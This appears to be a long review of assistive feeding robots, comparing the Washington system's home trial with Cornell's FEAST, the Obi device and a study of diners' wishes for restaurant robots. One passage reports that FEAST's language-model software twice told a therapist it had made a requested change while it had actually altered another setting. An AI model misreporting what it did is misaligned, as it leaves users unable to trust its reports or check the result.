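Ko wanted to adjust only some parts of the system. He called the settings menu "the sweet spot" because he did not have to write code. But when the researchers showed him the planning scene and discussed ways to customize it, he told them to "totally automate that". The paper still lists a customizable planning scene among the improvements users need. The two fixed scenes may well be too few, but Ko's answer suggests that the software should build the scene itself, perhaps with a way for the user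 to correct it.

### How well the first two lessons hold up

The first lesson is that people eat in too many different physical arrangements to plan for, and that customizability lets users adapt the robot to theirs. The second is that departures from normal operation ("off-nominals") will happen, and that variable autonomy lets users overcome them. The best evidence for both is the single-joint approach to the mouth, which nobody on the team had designed and which required both an adjustable posture and direct control of the joints. Nanavati and colleagues say they had underestimated how often users would need such controls.

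The lessons do not apply to every problem. Ko wanted the arm to approach from below, but it came at eye level whatever settings he chose. He also needed another person to move the laptop or put on the cap. He needed control partly because of faults that engineers could fix. A sturdier camera housing would have improved the robot's aim. The robot detected faces with a technique published in 2001, and a newer one might have coped better with the light. With better autonomy, the controls would still be useful, but users might need them much less often than Ko did.

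The larger weakness is that only Ko used the full set of controls during a meal. He had helped design the system, and what he learned doing so probably helped him think of changing "resting" to make steering easier. A newcomer might give up or ask a caregiver to take the fork. Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge "potential CR biases" (CR stands for community researcher) and propose trials in other people's homes to address them. In the campus trial, five people with no role in the design recovered from many errors, which partly fills the gap, but they used only the basic buttons.

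### Asking for changes in words

A team led from Cornell University has tried giving users control in a different way, by letting them ask for changes in ordinary language. Its robot, described in *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), can also hold a drink and bring a cloth to the user's mouth. FEAST's senior author, Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, led the 2020 autonomy study at Washington, and the Cornell and Washington groups both contributed to a demonstration, Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues' *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System*.

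When a FEAST user types or speaks a request, a language model, GPT-4o, translates it into changes to the robot's program. Ordinary software then checks the changes, accepting only values within fixed ranges, such as a waiting time of 5 to 100 seconds, and only three kinds of new step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from certain tested positions. GPT-4o then summarizes the result for the user. Users can also create a gesture by recording a few examples, which GPT-4o uses to write a program that detects it.

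The FEAST team interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and sorted their requests into 46 types. By the team's own assessment, FEAST can handle 36 of them and the Washington system 17. Many of the types involve things the Washington team did not try to build, such as drinking, wiping and gestures, so the totals are a poor measure of how well each robot adapts to a room. The comparison favors Washington on that point, because its users can change the fixed arm configurations themselves, while FEAST's users need an experimenter to do it. Ko checked these settings at the start of every meal.

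Two community researchers tested FEAST in their homes in January 2025. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis, and Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury that leaves him very little movement in his head and neck. Each had three meals after an introductory one, though one of Howe's was only a protein shake. In the five meals with solid food, the robot picked up an average of 89% of bites and transferred 93%. It picked up at least 80% of bites in four of these meals and transferred at least 80% in all five, better than the Washington robot did in Ko's home. But the food and the users were different, and experimenters had adjusted the arm's configurations for each new setting.

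Over the six meals, experimenters intervened 18 times and answered 20 questions. The totals leave out two other meals with Howe that ended early, one because he ran out of time and one because the arm fell, probably after a drop in voltage.

Users can adapt the robot to their own needs by telling it what they want. Howe created a signal, holding his mouth open for five seconds, so that talking would not summon the fork. Whitneck asked the arm to retreat after every bite because it stood between Whitneck and a companion. A single sentence can change settings for the fork, the cup and the cloth at once, which saves effort for someone like Howe, who operates a screen with a dot on his nose.

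The same breadth caused mistakes. Whitneck wanted to press a button at the end of each sip, but the model also applied the change to bites and wiping. Getting the right combination took five requests and two questions. One of Howe's requests was probably meant to begin with "stop", but the software received that word as "top", and the model turned on the confirmation pages he was trying to remove.

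A more worrying error occurred when an occupational therapist who was new to FEAST asked the robot to bring food without waiting for an open mouth. Twice the software reported that it had made the change when it had altered a different setting. The therapist discovered this by asking whether the open-mouth signal was still necessary, and a reworded request then worked. Jenamani and colleagues note that the software's explanations also come from a language model and can be wrong too. Ko's settings screen is slower to use, but he could watch the arm move and judge the result for himself. The therapist still found FEAST easy to adjust, rating it 4.6 out of 5 on average, and preferred the adjusted robot in all ten scenarios.

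FEAST's home trial, which used a different robot, gives some support to the second lesson. When the software couldn't detect food in poor light, users manually chose a pickup motion and a point on the plate. When a transfer failed and the arm returned to the plate with the food still on the fork, they told it to spear an empty spot so that they could keep the bite and try again. Like Ko's single-joint motion, this used controls meant for something else to get around a fault.

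Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) compare the two systems in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* and conclude that nobody has yet combined use in social settings with individual customization for a wide range of people. Kashyap and Alves-Oliveira had both worked on earlier papers with the Washington team. The two home trials cannot show how well a wide range of people would manage with the robots, because Ko, Whitneck and Howe had all helped design the ones they tested. Jenamani and colleagues likewise warn that their own results may be affected, since people who know a system from its development may find it less demanding than others would.

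## What the robot changed at mealtimes, and what it did not

All six people on campus used the robot to feed themselves a meal, and four of them never feed themselves otherwise. To compare the robot with a caregiver, Nanavati and colleagues read each person seven statements about both. The table shows the answers to five of the statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Each cell lists the caregiver's score first and the robot's second.

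| Statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Ko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I get my next bite when I want it | 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | −1 → 1 | −2 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| I decide what food is in my next bite | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| I feel a sense of independence | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | −2 → 2 | 0 → 1 | −1 → 2 |
| I am confident that I will remain safe | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
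| I am confident that I will remain clean | 0 → 1 | −1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

All six participants felt more independent with the robot, and P4's answer went from one end of the scale to the other. They already felt they could choose their food with a caregiver, and nobody rated the robot lower on this. The timing of bites improved for three people but got worse for P3 and for P1, who had to wait for pauses in the conversation to give voice commands.

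The safety results are less favorable than Nanavati and colleagues make them sound. They point out that four of the five participants, and Ko, were confident of staying safe with the robot, but four of these six people had been more confident with a caregiver. P3's confidence fell the most, to neutral, after a meal in which the arm swung unexpectedly and the emergency stop did not register. Cleanliness improved for four people and got worse for P3 and P5.

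With so few people and no significance tests, a one-point change means little. The gain in independence is more convincing because all six answers moved in the same direction. Politeness toward the researchers may have contributed to this gain, but the same people gave the robot lower scores for safety. They were also comparing their long experience with caregivers to a single meal with the robot, during which a researcher kept them company.

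### Workload and usability

The NASA Task Load Index covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did. The researchers converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the six. A lower score means less work. They compared this score with an average of 37 from 41 earlier studies with "special-needs users".

The System Usability Scale has ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use". Each contributes up to ten points, with the scoring reversed for negative statements, so the best total is 100. The letter grades are based on a comparison with more than 400 studies, and a C is average.

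| Person | Workload | Usability | Grade | Would like to use it frequently | Otherwise feeds self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 17.5 | 62.5 | D | agrees | never |
| P2 | 29.2 | 65 | C | agrees | never |
| P3 | 38.3 | 42.5 | F | strongly disagrees | sometimes |
| P4 | 20 | 92.5 | A+ | strongly agrees | never |
| P5 | 19.2 | 77.5 | B+ | disagrees | sometimes |
| Ko | 19.2 | 82.5 | A | strongly agrees | never |

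Only P3's workload was above the average from earlier studies, by about one point. Some of the work came from the devices people used to operate the app. P2 had to pull herself sideways on her armrest to reach the top of her phone with a stylus, and she rated the physical demand at 50, compared with an average of 27. P1, who used his voice, rated it zero. After each bite, Ko had to move his head around the fork to get back to his joystick.

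The usability scores vary much more. P3's score was an F, probably because he already owns a 3D-printed holder that lets him lift a fork to his mouth, using the table as a fulcrum. He could have used it to spear everything he ate that day. On all five statements in the first table, he rated feeding himself at least as highly as using the robot. The robot took less physical energy than his own tool but considerably more mental energy. He thought the robot would help "others who can't use a [self-feeding] system like me". His 14 missed bites and the failed emergency stop probably lowered his score too.

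P5, who has a strap that holds a fork to her hand, gave the robot a B+. She felt that it fed her some bites she might not have been able to spear herself, but she did not expect to want it often. P1, who can't feed himself, gave it a D but wanted to use it frequently. Across the six participants, wanting to use the robot was more closely related to whether the person had another way to eat alone than to the usability grade they gave it. Six people are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a good usability score is a poor guide to who would want the robot.

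When the researchers asked what to improve first, four of the five participants chose speed, and the fifth, P3, chose portability and independent operation. Participants' top three priorities also included robustness to errors, safety and customizability. The demand for speed is understandable, since a typical bite takes a minute or more, but participants in the 2023 social-dining interviews had complained of feeling pressured by a fork waiting at their mouths. A faster robot that still waits for a button press could satisfy both groups.

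### Ko's five goals

Ko tried each of his five goals for the home trial at least once and felt he achieved three. He ate dinner while watching television, ate dinner with a caregiver, and fed himself while a caregiver did the laundry. He did not manage to eat breakfast or a snack while working.

This is partly because of how he works. He writes by dictation, so he can't write while chewing. He found that he had to watch the robot, so he can't read while it feeds him. He also clicks by sucking air through a straw on his mouth joystick, which is a choking hazard with food in his mouth. Television is easier because he can listen to it while watching the arm. If a caregiver fed him at his desk, his eyes would be free for reading, but he still couldn't dictate with his mouth full.

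The researchers' presence was another obstacle. Ko said that without them he would have left the plate beside him all day, taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another. He could have done this "guilt-free" because nobody would have been waiting for him. The trial may therefore have underestimated how useful the robot could be during work. But the researchers also did much of the work around each meal, which made the robot look easier to live with than it would be without their help. Nanavati and colleagues say that researchers should eventually be absent from such trials.

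Ko's view of the two missed goals changed during the week, as he came to think that eating deserved his attention more than finishing a task did. He enjoyed the robot most at dinner, when he was eating for pleasure, and less at breakfast and snack time, when he felt he should be working. But one of his best meals was Wednesday's breakfast, when so many bites succeeded that he described "a flow state". He also found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even if it took three times as long, because he does not always like how other people feed him.

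The paper's third lesson, drawn from these experiences, is that the benefits of an assistive robot depend on context. A robot that helps with only some meals may still be a worthwhile addition to the tools that a person and their caregivers use. Ko expected to use the robot for pizza, which it handled well, but not for every meal.

### What caregivers still had to do

The occupational therapist judged that the robot raised Ko's independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", three levels higher on Medicare's six-level scale. The *GG Self Care and Mobility Activities Decision Tree* from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, defines "dependent", the lowest level, as a helper doing all of the effort. At the "supervision or touching assistance" level, the person completes the activity while a helper gives verbal cues or a steadying touch, throughout or from time to time. For Ko, this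 meant having a caregiver on standby.

The next level up is for people who need help only before or after an activity. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *RAI Manual Guidance on Coding GG0130 and GG0170 Items* (2020) gives cutting up food and setting up an assistive device as examples. That is very close to the team's goal for the system. By this measure, Ko made a large gain but finished one level short of the goal. The rating is a single judgment by a therapist who co-wrote the paper, and it describes meals at which the researchers were running the robot's software.

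One caregiver said that on standby she checked whether the robot had dropped anything, handed Ko a napkin, refilled his plate, and watched the film while he chewed. Ko fed himself with the robot, but she could not have left him alone with it for the evening.

All three caregivers saw limits on how often they would use the robot. The live-in caregiver, who had worked with Ko for 25 years, said the caregivers have to feed him when he is in a rush, because there is no time to set up the robot. Ko had already decided against robot breakfasts on the days he spends in bed, because his care takes longer on those mornings. Another caregiver thought the robot placed "too many limits" on Ko's diet. The third cooked carrots and zucchini for the Friday dinner and watched the robot pick up the carrots but not the zucchini, which she thought was too soft or too small. She expected to get better at preparing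 food for the robot after a few more meals.

Ko said that if the robot took too long to set up and adjust, his caregivers would offer to feed him instead, "and that would be reasonable". A faster setup could matter as much to his independence as a faster arm. Nanavati and colleagues propose designing the setup and maintenance procedures with caregivers, who had a much smaller part in developing the robot than Schrenk and Ko did.

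### The cost of a robot

Nanavati and colleagues compare the roughly $50,000 cost of their system with $8,625 for Obi and $6,500 for the Neater Eater, another table-mounted feeder. Obi now often costs more. The eSpecial Needs retail page *Obi 3 Robotic Feeding Device* lists the current model at $12,950, reduced from $19,950. Rehab-Store's *Obi Robotic Independent Feeding Device* still shows $8,625, beside a second price of $9,585. Pisces Health still offers the Neater Eater but lists no price.

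Even at $12,950, Obi costs about a quarter as much as the Washington system. The real gap is probably wider, because the team priced research robots without a published cost by adding up the prices of their commercial parts. That total excludes assembly, support and a seller's profit, though manufacturing in quantity could lower the cost of the parts.

The Washington robot's extra cost mainly pays for flexibility. School Health's *Obi Robotic Feeding Device* explains that Obi scoops food from four compartments with a spoon and delivers it to a fixed place, which a caregiver sets by guiding the arm by hand. Unlike the Washington robot, Obi can't detect food on an ordinary plate or locate a face, but it can serve liquids.

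A simpler robot can also please its users. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (2026), by Fairman and three co-authors, describes a one-week trial in homes, schools and clinics. Fifteen people who needed help with eating, six of them children, completed the follow-up. The nine aged 15 or over gave Obi an average usability score of 82.8, compared with 70.4 from the six people on campus. The scores do not allow a fair comparison of the robots, because the Obi users had at least five meals to get used to the device and mostly had different conditions from the campus group, such as cerebral palsy. Obi's manufacturer also sponsored the study, its employees screened the participants, and one author owns part of the company.

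Users don't always have to pay for Obi themselves, an advantage that usability scores don't measure. Fairman reports that the Veterans Health Administration, state Medicaid programs and private insurers have all funded it. But users were less comfortable with it around other people. One adult said it was like bringing a briefcase that took up half the table, and that they would not feel comfortable taking it to a restaurant.

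### What people want in a restaurant

For a 2026 paper on eating in restaurants, Kashyap and colleagues asked six disabled people to imagine a robot that would suit them there. The five women and one man had conditions including quadriplegia, Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis. Four needed help with the whole meal, and two only with tasks such as cutting food or drinking. Each took part in a session of 75 to 90 minutes, at home or at the university.

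Participants chose an occasion, such as a family dinner or a business meal, and described it aloud scene by scene. A program sent their words to an image generator, which turned them into a six-panel storyboard. The researchers then asked about nine moments in the story, such as waiting for food or sharing a dish, and about how the robot should look. They analyzed what people said rather than the pictures, because the generator sometimes added details or misrepresented a person's abilities.

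The participants wanted help with much more than getting food to their mouths. They imagined a robot that could turn the pages of a menu, pass a plate across the table, raise a glass for a toast, take a bank card out of a wallet and help them find a way out past the chairs. They wanted several ways to give it commands, because their hands may tire and a restaurant may be noisy. They wanted the robot itself to communicate very little. One suggested a beep, and another suggested colored lights to show what it was about to do. They also wanted a caregiver to be able to correct the robot if it misunderstood.

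People disagreed about the robot's character. Some wanted a plain black arm that nobody would notice, while one man wanted a colorful robot with a bow tie. One woman pictured a robot called Claire that would introduce itself and have pretend food on its own plate, so that it would seem to be eating too.

Kashyap and colleagues compare the ideal to "white glove service", the attentive, personal kind found in expensive restaurants. They recommend that robots anticipate a diner's needs, for instance by preparing to pay as the meal ends. This has to be reconciled with their finding that people wanted to stay in charge and wanted the robot to support shared customs, such as a toast, without starting them. A robot that acts on a wrong guess in front of friends could embarrass the diner more than one that waits.

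The study shows what people would like if there were no practical limits. The participants saw a picture of a Kinova arm but did not eat with one, and they did not have to trade any of these abilities against speed, reliability or price. Ko had to make such choices during his week at home, and he settled for a robot that could manage pizza but not ramen. Many of the restaurant tasks would also require an arm on a moving base. Nanavati and colleagues' comparison includes two older research robots of that kind. One cost about $400,000, and the other cost $17,950, but the user of the cheaper one had to steer it, and each bite took five and a half minutes.

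The participants considered who would pay for the robot. Some saw it as a medical device that insurance should cover, as it already covers some Kinova arms. One would rather hire it for an outing, and another imagined restaurants providing "one arm per table" for any customer who wanted it. With a shared robot, people wouldn't have to pay for their own or bring it along, but one woman pointed out that somebody would have to clean it between diners.
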